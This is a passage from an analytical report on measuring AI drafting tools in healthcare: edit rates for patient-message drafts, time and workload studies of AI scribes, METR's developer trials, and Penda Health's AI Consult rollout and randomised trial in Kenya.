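The researchers also scored themes more loosely, checking whether both texts did the same kinds of thing, such as expressing empathy or asking about symptoms. They tested commercial models on 100 partly synthetic messages, with and without a description of these themes in the prompt. Three clinicians each replied to 40 of the messages, so the researchers could treat one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician.

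| Who wrote the draft | Precision | Recall | F1 for content | F1 for themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, plain prompt | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain prompt | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS, plain prompt | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with themes | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with themes | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
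| GPT-OSS, with themes | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Another clinician | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The best model scored 0.26, while another clinician's reply scored only 0.24, so a low score does not necessarily mean a poor draft. Two competent clinicians may ask different questions or give different advice about when to call back. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that drafts will need to fit individual clinicians to save much more editing.

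Some of the mismatch came from the models. With a plain prompt, only 2% of drafts from three smaller models included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. Medical assessments appeared in 89% of the drafts and 34% of the replies. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

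Seegmiller and colleagues interpret F1 as the share of editing that a draft saves, so they estimate that the best models would save 25–26%. But this saving is relative to deleting the whole draft and writing a new reply. In the five-sentence example, starting over would take eight deletions and five additions, while editing would take six deletions and three additions, a saving of 31%. A clinician who never received a draft would only have to write five sentences, while one with the draft would read eight, delete six and write three.

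The university's press release reports that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves, but the study timed neither task. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* goes further, reporting that drafts "often create more editing work than they save". The study can't support that claim, and the press release leaves measuring editing time to future work. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a San Diego study that did time physicians, found longer reading times but no change in reply times.

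Of the 146,000 conversations in the headline figure, the researchers set aside 144,000 for training models, and the scores come from three test sets with 700 messages in all. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guessed in the press release that physicians would benefit substantially only if they had to edit less than 30% of a draft. This is a useful hypothesis for a time study, but a hospital shouldn't treat it as an established threshold.

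### Clinical notes

The same measurement problem affects medical records. Ambient AI systems listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, published in 2026, criticises earlier evaluations for giving each note an overall similarity score without showing what changed. Replacing "denies chest pain" with "reports chest pain" alters one word of a 400-word note, or 0.25% of the text, but could change how the next doctor treats the patient.

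Doctors also edit notes to add information the software never had. If a doctor examines a patient's abdomen without describing it aloud, the software can't include the findings, and the doctor has to add them. A hospital that counted this addition as a drafting error would overstate the software's errors. If the hospital keeps the recording, adjudicators can distinguish such additions from drafting errors by checking whether anyone mentioned the findings.

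### What low and high edit rates can mean

A low edit rate is good news if the drafts are accurate and complete, but it could also mean that reviewers are too busy to read them properly. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, more than a third of physicians sent each dangerously flawed draft unchanged. Reading times can provide a rough check, since a physician who sends a 100-word draft three seconds after opening it can't have read it carefully.

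Reviewers may also lower their standards. A physician who would normally ask a patient three questions might accept a polite draft that asks none, because nothing in it is wrong. A hospital could check for this by withholding drafts from a random selection of messages and comparing the replies. If 36% of replies written without drafts ask about symptoms but only 15% of those written with drafts do, the drafts are changing patients' care.

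The edit rate can also be low because staff discard the worst drafts. At Stanford, a rate based only on the 132 drafts that clinicians used would have left out the other 1,438.

A high edit rate may reflect poor drafts or clinicians' personal style. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, physicians barely agreed on which drafts were usable, scoring 0.012 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means that one physician's rating doesn't help predict another's. A hospital can separate style from quality by giving the same draft to several clinicians. The draft is probably at fault if they all correct the same sentence, but the changes are more likely to be preferences if each clinician rewrites a different part.

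Even when reviewers consider an edit necessary, the reason may not be safety. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that physicians found 58% of GPT-4's drafts acceptable without editing and 7% unsafe if left unedited. Even if all the unsafe drafts were among the 42% that needed editing, they made up only one in six of those.

### Checking a sample of drafts

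To interpret an edit rate, an organisation needs reviewers to assess both edited and unchanged drafts blind, with separate verdicts on the original draft and the sent version.

Suppose two clinics each use 1,000 drafts and edit 400 of them, so both have an edit rate of 40%. Experts review 100 edited drafts and 100 unchanged ones from each clinic, then use the results to estimate totals for all 1,000 drafts at each clinic.

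| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in the 400 edited drafts | 120 | 20 |
| Errors that staff removed by editing | 112 | 4 |
| Serious errors in the 600 unchanged drafts | 6 | 60 |
| Errors that reached patients | 14 | 76 |

Clinic B's drafts contain fewer serious errors than clinic A's (80 compared with 126), but its patients receive more than five times as many. Clinic B's staff mostly edit for style, while clinic A's staff edit the drafts that need correcting. Neither the edit rate nor the edit distance would show this difference, because a rewritten greeting can change more text than a corrected dose.

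The estimate of six errors comes from the one error the experts found in a sample of 100 of clinic A's unchanged drafts. With a sample that small, the true rate could be nearly 5%, or 28 errors in the 600 drafts. The clinic should therefore review more unchanged drafts before relying on the result.

An organisation can save expert time by having an AI judge choose which drafts to review, but it then has to correct the error rate for that choice. In the Stanford check, the physician found errors in 57 of 100 drafts, but the researchers had drawn half the sample from drafts that the AI judge had flagged. It flagged only about a fifth of drafts overall, so the 57% probably overstates how common errors are. If the physician had found errors in 40 of 50 flagged drafts and 17 of 50 unflagged ones, weighting the two groups at 20% and 80% would reduce the estimate to 43%. The physician also counted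 problems such as poor tone as errors, so a hospital would need a separate count of errors that could harm a patient.

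## Time and workload studies

Even a draft that needs few edits can cost time, because someone has to read it first. Let T be the time it takes to write a reply without a draft, r the time to review a draft, and e the time to edit one. Staff use a share u of drafts unchanged, edit a share d and reject a share x, and these shares add up to 1. They review every draft, edit some, and write a new reply whenever they reject one, so the expected time per reply is:

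r + d·e + x·T

Suppose a reply takes 5 minutes to write unaided and a draft takes 2 minutes to edit.

| Clinic | Review time | Used unchanged | Edited | Rejected | Expected time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 minutes | 10% | 30% | 60% | 5.1 minutes |
| Second | 1.5 minutes | 30% | 40% | 30% | 3.8 minutes |
| Third | 3.5 minutes | 30% | 40% | 30% | 5.8 minutes |

The first clinic loses a little time because its staff usually review a draft and then write the whole reply anyway. The second saves 1.2 minutes per reply. The third has the same 70% acceptance rate as the second but loses 0.8 minutes, perhaps because its staff check each statement against the patient's record.

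Drafts save time only if the formula gives less than T, so the review time r must be less than u·T + d·(T − e). In the second and third clinics, that limit is 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 3, or 2.7 minutes. A clinic that knows its acceptance and edit rates but not its review time can't tell whether drafts save time.

Drafts with a low acceptance rate can still save time if staff can recognise the bad ones quickly. If staff in the first clinic could dismiss a useless draft in 15 seconds, their average review time would fall to 0.75 minutes and the expected time to 4.35 minutes, even though they would still reject 60% of drafts.

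The formula leaves out time spent correcting errors after a reply is sent. Let m be the increase, compared with unaided replies, in the share of replies that staff later have to correct, and let c be the time each correction takes. The total time is then r + d·e + x·T + m·c. The second clinic's saving disappears if an extra 2% of replies each take an hour to correct, since this adds an average of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes per reply. Hasty review lowers r immediately but raises m weeks later, so a study that stops timing when the reply is sent will favour careless reviewers. Harm to patients can't be converted into minutes, and a clinic should count it separately.

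### Early studies of message drafts

The San Diego study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, tested GPT-4 drafts in 2023. Of the 52 physicians who volunteered, 25 chosen at random got drafts immediately and the other 27 got them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments who hadn't volunteered were a comparison group. The hospital's software logged when each physician selected a message, began a reply and sent it.

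Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts was associated with a 21.8% increase in reading time (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and a 17.9% increase in reply length. Reply time fell by 5.9%, but the interval ranged from a 16.6% decrease to a 6.2% increase, so it may not have changed.

These changes amount to only a few seconds per message. Before the drafts were introduced, physicians in the first group typically spent 26 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds replying, so the percentages work out to about 6 more seconds of reading and 4 fewer of replying. The averages include replies for which the physician ignored the draft, so they measure the overall effect of turning the feature on rather than the time saved by a good draft.

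The study could also have missed a modest benefit. The researchers calculated that they needed 46 physicians to detect a 20% reduction in time spent answering messages. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting a 5% reduction would take about 16 times as many physicians, or more than 700.

One of the study's examples suggests why replies grew longer without becoming quicker to write. The physician kept the draft's friendly remarks about the Fourth of July and a billing problem, which a busy physician might have skipped, but still did most of the medical thinking, rewriting much of the advice about a prescription. The draft had 160 words and the final reply had 173.

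Stanford's first pilot, in which clinicians used 20% of drafts, also found no time saving. But Hu and colleagues note in their review that the clinicians reported significantly lower task load and work exhaustion. Task load, a measure of how demanding the work feels, fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale.

That is a large drop, but only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and people who liked the drafts may have been more likely to respond. The pilot also had no control group and compared each clinician's results with their own from the previous five weeks, so some of the improvement could have come from a quieter period at work. Later studies show a similar split. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and describes measured time savings as inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

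### Trials of AI note-writing

There is better evidence that ambient AI systems that draft clinical notes, often called AI scribes, save time. This fits the formula, because a note usually takes longer to write than a message and doctors have to write one for nearly every visit.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 238 physicians at UCLA from November 2024 to January 2025. One group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another could use Nabla, and the third worked as usual. Time spent on notes fell 9.5% in the Nabla group compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The 1.7% fall in the DAX group was not statistically significant.

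UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the Nabla group's average time per note fell by 41 seconds, while the control group's fell by 18 seconds. The difference is 23 seconds per note, or about 8 minutes a day for a physician who sees 20 patients.

Physicians used the Nabla scribe in only 29.5% of visits. If all the time saved came from those visits, the saving would be about 78 seconds per visit. Physicians probably used the scribe where they expected it to help, so a hospital that required it in every visit would not necessarily more than triple its savings.

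The second randomised trial found a larger effect. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 66 practitioners in Wisconsin received a scribe made by Abridge in three randomly assigned waves. They used it for a median of 71% of notes, more than twice the share at UCLA. Time on notes fell by 0.34 hours, or about 20 minutes, per eight-hour day.

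Afshar and Baumann also found an apparent reduction in work outside normal hours, but it depended on a few extreme values. When they left out the top 3% of observations, the estimated reduction was 0.19 hours and no longer statistically significant. They attribute the extreme values to scaling everyone's hours to a standard day. For example, if a practitioner sees patients for one hour and writes notes for two hours that evening, scaling the patient time up to eight hours turns the two hours of evening work into 16. The reduction in note time remained after a similar check.

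A much larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall, which suggests that they spent some of the saved time on other tasks in the system. Work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly.

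Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time checking notes, answering messages or reviewing records. That is plausible, but the gap of 2.6 minutes is small and the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap could be due to chance. Adopters also saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

Clinicians who used a scribe in at least half their visits saved 27.3 minutes of documentation time. In the paper, they make up about 32% of adopters, but that figure counts the 452 adopters whose use was unknown as lighter users. Among adopters whose use was known, the share is 43%. Clinicians who save the most time have the most reason to keep using the tool, so the 27.3 minutes may not apply to others.

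### Why the comparison group matters

Documentation time can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among physicians without the scribe. The reduction was 12 seconds larger among scribe users, whereas a before-and-after comparison of that group alone would have shown a 30-second reduction.

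Time savings are also hard to interpret when physicians decide visit by visit whether to use an AI scribe. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) reports that visits with a scribe had 72.6 fewer seconds of documentation, after adjustment for urgency and other recorded differences. If physicians tended to use the scribe for patients with simple histories, some of that saving would have occurred without it. The study also measured only documentation during the shift, so time spent finishing a note at home would be counted as time saved.

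Appointments don't always get shorter when doctors type less. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation of primary care visits, documentation fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, but the visits were not significantly shorter. Doctors may have spent the saved time talking to the patient, which is a benefit but doesn't make room for more appointments. The Kenyan trial described in the next section also covers consultation length.

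### Errors in the notes

Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant inaccuracies appeared "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns. They may have missed others, as in the experiments with planted errors. The trial recorded one mild safety event.

AI scribes do less well in blind comparisons of unedited notes. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them, and the human notes scored higher for every visit. For a patient with back pain, human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

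The clinicians in that study had no patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than their usual ones. In Wisconsin, a language model gave 7,966 notes an average score of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Veterans study, because the notes and judges were different. But an average doesn't show how many notes contained a serious error, and an AI judge may overlook mistakes that another AI made.

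Editing can turn a poor draft into a good note, but it uses up some of the time saved. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews says that review now takes up the time that was saved. The randomised trials suggest that some time is still saved on average, because their measurements of time spent on notes should include corrections.

The trials measured the time physicians spent reviewing notes, which may be less than the notes needed. The 23 seconds saved per note at UCLA is about enough time to read 90 words. If catching the remaining errors required another careful read of each note, most or all of the saving could disappear.

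### A comparison from software development

Software developers are a useful comparison because they also review AI drafts. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, most reported making major changes to its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its work. The developers knew their large, complicated projects well, which made it harder for the AI to help.

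Those tools are now old, and the slowdown has probably reversed. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them unaided. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

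### Why felt and measured savings differ

Nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so people have to guess how long it would otherwise have taken. A physician will probably notice a page of text that appeared without any typing but miss the six extra seconds spent reading each message. Physicians in UCLA's control group became faster without any new tool, and they might well have credited a tool if they had been using one.

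Some studies rely on staff's estimates from memory. The main outcome in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* is how long staff remembered documentation taking before and after they had the scribe. The large number of notes can't correct for errors in memory that staff have in common.

Expectations also affect what people report. In a survey by METR (2026), workers reported a median threefold increase in speed from AI, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. This difference may arise because people use AI for extra tasks that aren't worth much. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group surveyed, possibly because they knew that earlier measurements had differed from what people believed.

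AI can reduce mental effort even when it doesn't save time. Correcting a paragraph may be less tiring than writing one from scratch, and some developers in METR's study said that AI made their work less effortful. Hu and colleagues report that 72% of surveyed clinicians at Sutter Health thought drafts could reduce their mental load, but only 41% thought drafts could reduce their time in the inbox.

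The same may be true of scribes. In Wisconsin, the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, a large drop for a saving of 20 minutes a day. Practitioners interviewed after the trial said they focused more on the patient and felt less stress. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study, said in a statement from Mass General Brigham that modest time savings were unlikely to explain the whole reduction in burnout seen in earlier research.

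Physicians in both randomised trials knew whether they had a scribe, so enthusiasm may have improved their survey scores. Hospitals still have good reason to value lower exhaustion for its own sake, but they shouldn't schedule extra patients on the assumption that less exhausted physicians have more time.

### Work that moves to someone else

A tool can save one person's time by giving work to another. Suppose a bank's AI drafts reports on 100 alerts and saves the analysts 15 minutes on each.

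| Who does the work | Change in time | Total for 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 15 minutes less on each alert | 25 hours saved |
| Compliance officer | 20 minutes more on each of 30 escalated alerts | 10 hours added |
| Quality team | 90 minutes more on each of 8 faulty reports | 12 hours added |
| Whole bank | | 3 hours saved |

A study of only the analysts' time would report a saving of 25 hours. If the compliance officer earns more than the analysts, the bank may even lose money.

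Software companies seem to have run into this problem already. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. The data don't prove that AI caused these increases, but they show why counting a developer's output alone isn't enough.

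In medicine, the extra work may fall to whoever reads the text next, and it doesn't appear in the first doctor's log. San Diego's longer replies took patients more time to read, and a longer note can slow down the next doctor. If a scribe leaves out a symptom, a specialist may have to ask about it again.

After the Wisconsin trial, the number of practitioners using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 as the health system expanded its AI scribe, and costs fell by $4.4 million. A doctor who switched from a human scribe to the AI might save no time, or might even have more checking to do. In that case, the health system saves money without reducing the doctor's workload.

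Higher income can be misleading in the same way. UCSF reports that scribe users had higher financial productivity, but that it isn't clear whether they delivered more care or recorded and billed for it differently. Better coding can raise income even if clinicians treat no more patients. In Wisconsin, professional coders scored how well diagnosis codes matched the documentation, and AI-generated notes averaged 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for notes written by people.

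### What a workload study should record

A good study follows each case from its arrival to its last correction and records:

- the time that every person spends on it, including time on rejected drafts, work after hours and later repairs
- whether staff opened, used, edited or rejected the draft
- how many cases staff handled and how difficult they were
- the quality of the final work, as judged by experts who don't know whether AI helped
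- which version of the system produced the draft
- how demanding the work felt, reported separately from the time it took

Software logs can cover thousands of cases with little effort, but they don't show whether a physician with an open note is thinking, talking to the patient or taking a break. Direct observation can show this for a smaller number of cases. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes observers following nine clinicians through 169 consultations, with and without a scribe. Four clinicians began with the scribe and five without it, so growing used to being watched shouldn't favour either condition much.

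Researchers also need to keep the drafts to connect time with quality. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* collected the transcript of each consultation, the AI's uncorrected note and the final note at a Melbourne emergency department. Evaluators can compare all three to tell whether a review was quick because the draft was accurate or because the doctor missed something.

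Afshar and Baumann recommend continued monitoring because the vendor can change the software without notice, and the scribe in week 15 may not work like the one in week 2. Their team checked measures of daily documentation and use over rolling two-week periods and investigated any significant shift.

The best time to run a randomised comparison is before everyone has the tool. Nearly all of the ten Wisconsin practitioners interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the health system took the scribe away. A hospital that waits until its staff feel this way will struggle to find a control group, as METR did with developers. If it can't supply everyone at once, it can choose at random who gets the tool first and time both groups' work while the rest wait.

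## One system from shadow mode to a randomised trial

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. It has twice chosen at random which of its clinicians could use AI Consult, a new tool that uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit. Most of the tool's users are clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a fourth as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe largely on their own. Researchers have published results from the tool's first version, a rollout that used shadow mode, and a randomised trial.

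### Advice on request

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. Clinicians clicked a button in the patient's record, chose a kind of feedback, and received comments from OpenAI's GPT-4o that they could use or ignore. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team checked 100 early cases and found no unsafe advice.

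*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, less reassuring review. A panel of Kenyan physicians read 1,469 cases from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, a sample of 100 had less than one chance in 1,000 of containing none, so the two groups of reviewers were probably using different standards. Opinions also differed within the panel, since one physician flagged 10 of the 37 recommendations rated as major safety concerns. Follow-up checks found no patient who had come to harm.

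Korom and colleagues say that clinicians used this version in about 60% of visits. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that use rose from 4% in February 2024 to 47% by the end of September. The 60% figure may come from a later month. The denominators may also differ, because Obong’o and colleagues counted every visit, including dental and pharmacy visits, where hardly anyone used the tool.

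The panel read cases in which the clinician had used the tool, and in 62% of them the clinician made no change that the reviewers could trace to its advice. If the same proportion held for all visits where the tool was used, a use rate of 60% would mean that the tool influenced about 23% of all visits.

Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) but acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. This is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it appears. When the researchers rechecked the cases rated as major concerns, most involved an omission, such as the model endorsing a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "adopt" that advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan.

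Clinicians' own ratings revealed none of this. They rated 31% of the responses and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs up.

In interviews with Obong'o and colleagues, some clinicians said they consulted the tool only for complex or unclear cases. A clinician who was wrong but confident would therefore never see its advice. Penda responded by building a version that ran without a clinician having to request it.

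### Alerts in the background

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the prescription. It sends the notes so far to the model, without the patient's name, and shows one of three colours:

- Green means no concerns, and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
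- Red means a safety-critical concern, and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician can acknowledge a red alert and still leave everything as it was.

Much of the development work was about timing. Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward about reversing it. In another early design, acknowledging one red alert set off a new check of half-written notes, which could produce another red alert. Penda also had to relax its standard for patient histories, because the model kept flagging minor, reasonable omissions and risked alert fatigue.

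### Shadow mode as a control group

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the alerts to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, checking their notes in the same way and logging the colour of each result.

Korom and colleagues analysed 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians who saw alerts and 18,990 visits to 49 who didn't. These add up to 39,579, but the paper's headline figure is 39,849. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first group as 20,859, which matches the headline total, so 20,589 probably has two digits swapped.

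Penda used shadow mode to see what clinicians do about a problem when nobody points it out, whereas most organisations use it to compare a system's decisions with those of staff. A clinician who adds a missing temperature after a red alert may have been about to add it anyway, and the shadow group shows how often clinicians do so without an alert.

### The left-in-red measure

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final output was still red for at least one part of the record. If a clinician changed a prescription after a red alert, the tool checked the notes again and its output might turn yellow or green, but the visit stayed red if the clinician changed nothing.

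In the first month the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda found several causes. The tool had slowed down as more clinicians used it at once, so its advice often came too late. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. According to OpenAI, clinicians also ignored red alerts because they didn't realise how important the alerts were.

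Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, managers and respected colleagues coached clinicians to write notes during the visit and discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Penda also told each clinician in the alert group their left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers, which surprised many of them.

The rate in the alert group then fell to 20%, while the shadow group stayed at about 40%. The 10% of clinicians with the lowest rates reached zero. Those with the highest rates improved less, and their rates rose again towards the end, perhaps because they had stopped paying attention to the tool.

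| Near the end of the rollout | Clinicians who saw alerts | Clinicians in shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in which a first output was red | 35% | 45–50% |
| Visits left in red | 20% | About 40% |

In the alert group, the share of red visits fell by 15 points between the first output and the last, or about 43% of the visits that started red. The share also fell in the shadow group, where clinicians saw no alerts, by 5 to 10 points, or 11–20% of the visits that started red. These are net figures, since some visits turned red partway through. Without the shadow group, Penda might have credited the alerts with the whole 15-point fall.

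The share of visits in the alert group that started red (first row) had fallen from 45%, which also suggests that clinicians learned from the alerts. They may have become better at treating patients, or better at writing notes that the model would not rate red.

That doubt affects the whole measure, because the same model raises a concern and assesses whether the clinician has dealt with it. A clinician can clear an alert by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence to the notes. By the end of the rollout, notes in the alert group were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the shadow group. An alert can also stay red when it shouldn't. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

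Coaching and rankings made the problem worse by turning the left-in-red rate into a target. A clinician who wants a better rank has a reason to clear a red rating even when the model's advice is poor. The coaching may still have been worthwhile, but once it began, Penda could no longer treat a fall in the rate as independent evidence of better care.

### Blinded ratings by physicians

For independent evidence, Korom and colleagues asked 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had seen alerts, or that the study was about AI.

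In the main period, from March onwards, the alert group had 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The paper's other figures imply treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. These improvements are useful but much smaller than the halving of the left-in-red rate.

The ratings are also a way to check what the colours mean. This table shows how often the physicians found an error in a part of the record, grouped by the tool's final colour for that part.

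| Final colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in choosing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours helped predict errors in diagnosis and treatment, but not in the choice of tests. The physicians still found an error in a third of the visits that the tool marked green for treatment. The table combines both groups, so it doesn't show whether green meant the same thing after coaching. Penda could find out by comparing green visits in the two groups. If the physicians found more errors in the alert group's green visits, clinicians had probably been clearing alerts without fixing the underlying problem.

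Two language models also rated the notes, and their ratings mostly showed larger benefits than the physicians' did. GPT-4.1's ratings, for example, showed a 21.5% fall in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to meet one OpenAI model's criteria, so another OpenAI model might well have rated those notes favourably.

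The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Random disagreement like this would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. The physicians also saw only the notes, which is a more serious limitation. If one clinician asked about allergies and wrote down the answer, while another asked and didn't, the first would score better for the same care.

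Clinicians in the alert group also received individual coaching and rankings, so the study measures the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. During the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors were only 4% lower in the alert group, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But Penda was also fixing the software that month, so the later improvement can't be credited to coaching alone.

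OpenAI, whose model powers the tool, funded the study, selected the physicians, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Blinding the physicians protects their ratings from much of this conflict of interest, but the conflict could still have affected what the study measured and emphasised.

Clinicians who saw alerts also spent longer on each visit, typically 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes in the shadow group. About eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the shadow group said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients gave no answer.

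Other patient measures can make poor care look better. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because many had wanted a prescription.

### Patient safety reports

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, seven in the alert group and five in the shadow group. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. They thought following its advice might have prevented or reduced the harm in six of the 12 cases, three in each group.

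One of those six was a young adult in the shadow group who had chest pain and a fast heart rate. The tool logged several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician couldn't see them, and the patient died. Penda reviewed cases quickly after someone reported a problem, which was too late for this patient. Hiding alerts in a silent trial carries this risk, although nobody can know whether the clinician would have acted on them or whether acting would have saved the patient.

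An infant with a fever and low oxygen also died, this time in the alert group. The tool recommended oxygen, but this was early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't always appear on the screen, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen the recommendation.

The reports are weak evidence that the tool is safe, because they include only problems that somebody noticed and reported.

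### The randomised trial

Four days after the rollout ended, a largely different research team began a trial to test whether the tool helped patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the alerts, and enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

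The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians reviewed each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

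Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure in the AI group, but this interval includes 1, so the trial didn't show that the tool helped.

Agweyu and colleagues planned for a treatment failure rate of 2% in the control group and got it, although they say that treatment failed less often than they had expected, which made the estimate less precise. The bigger problem is that they designed the trial to detect a fall to 1%, and few tools could halve treatment failures at clinics that already did fairly well. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about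 139,000 patients.

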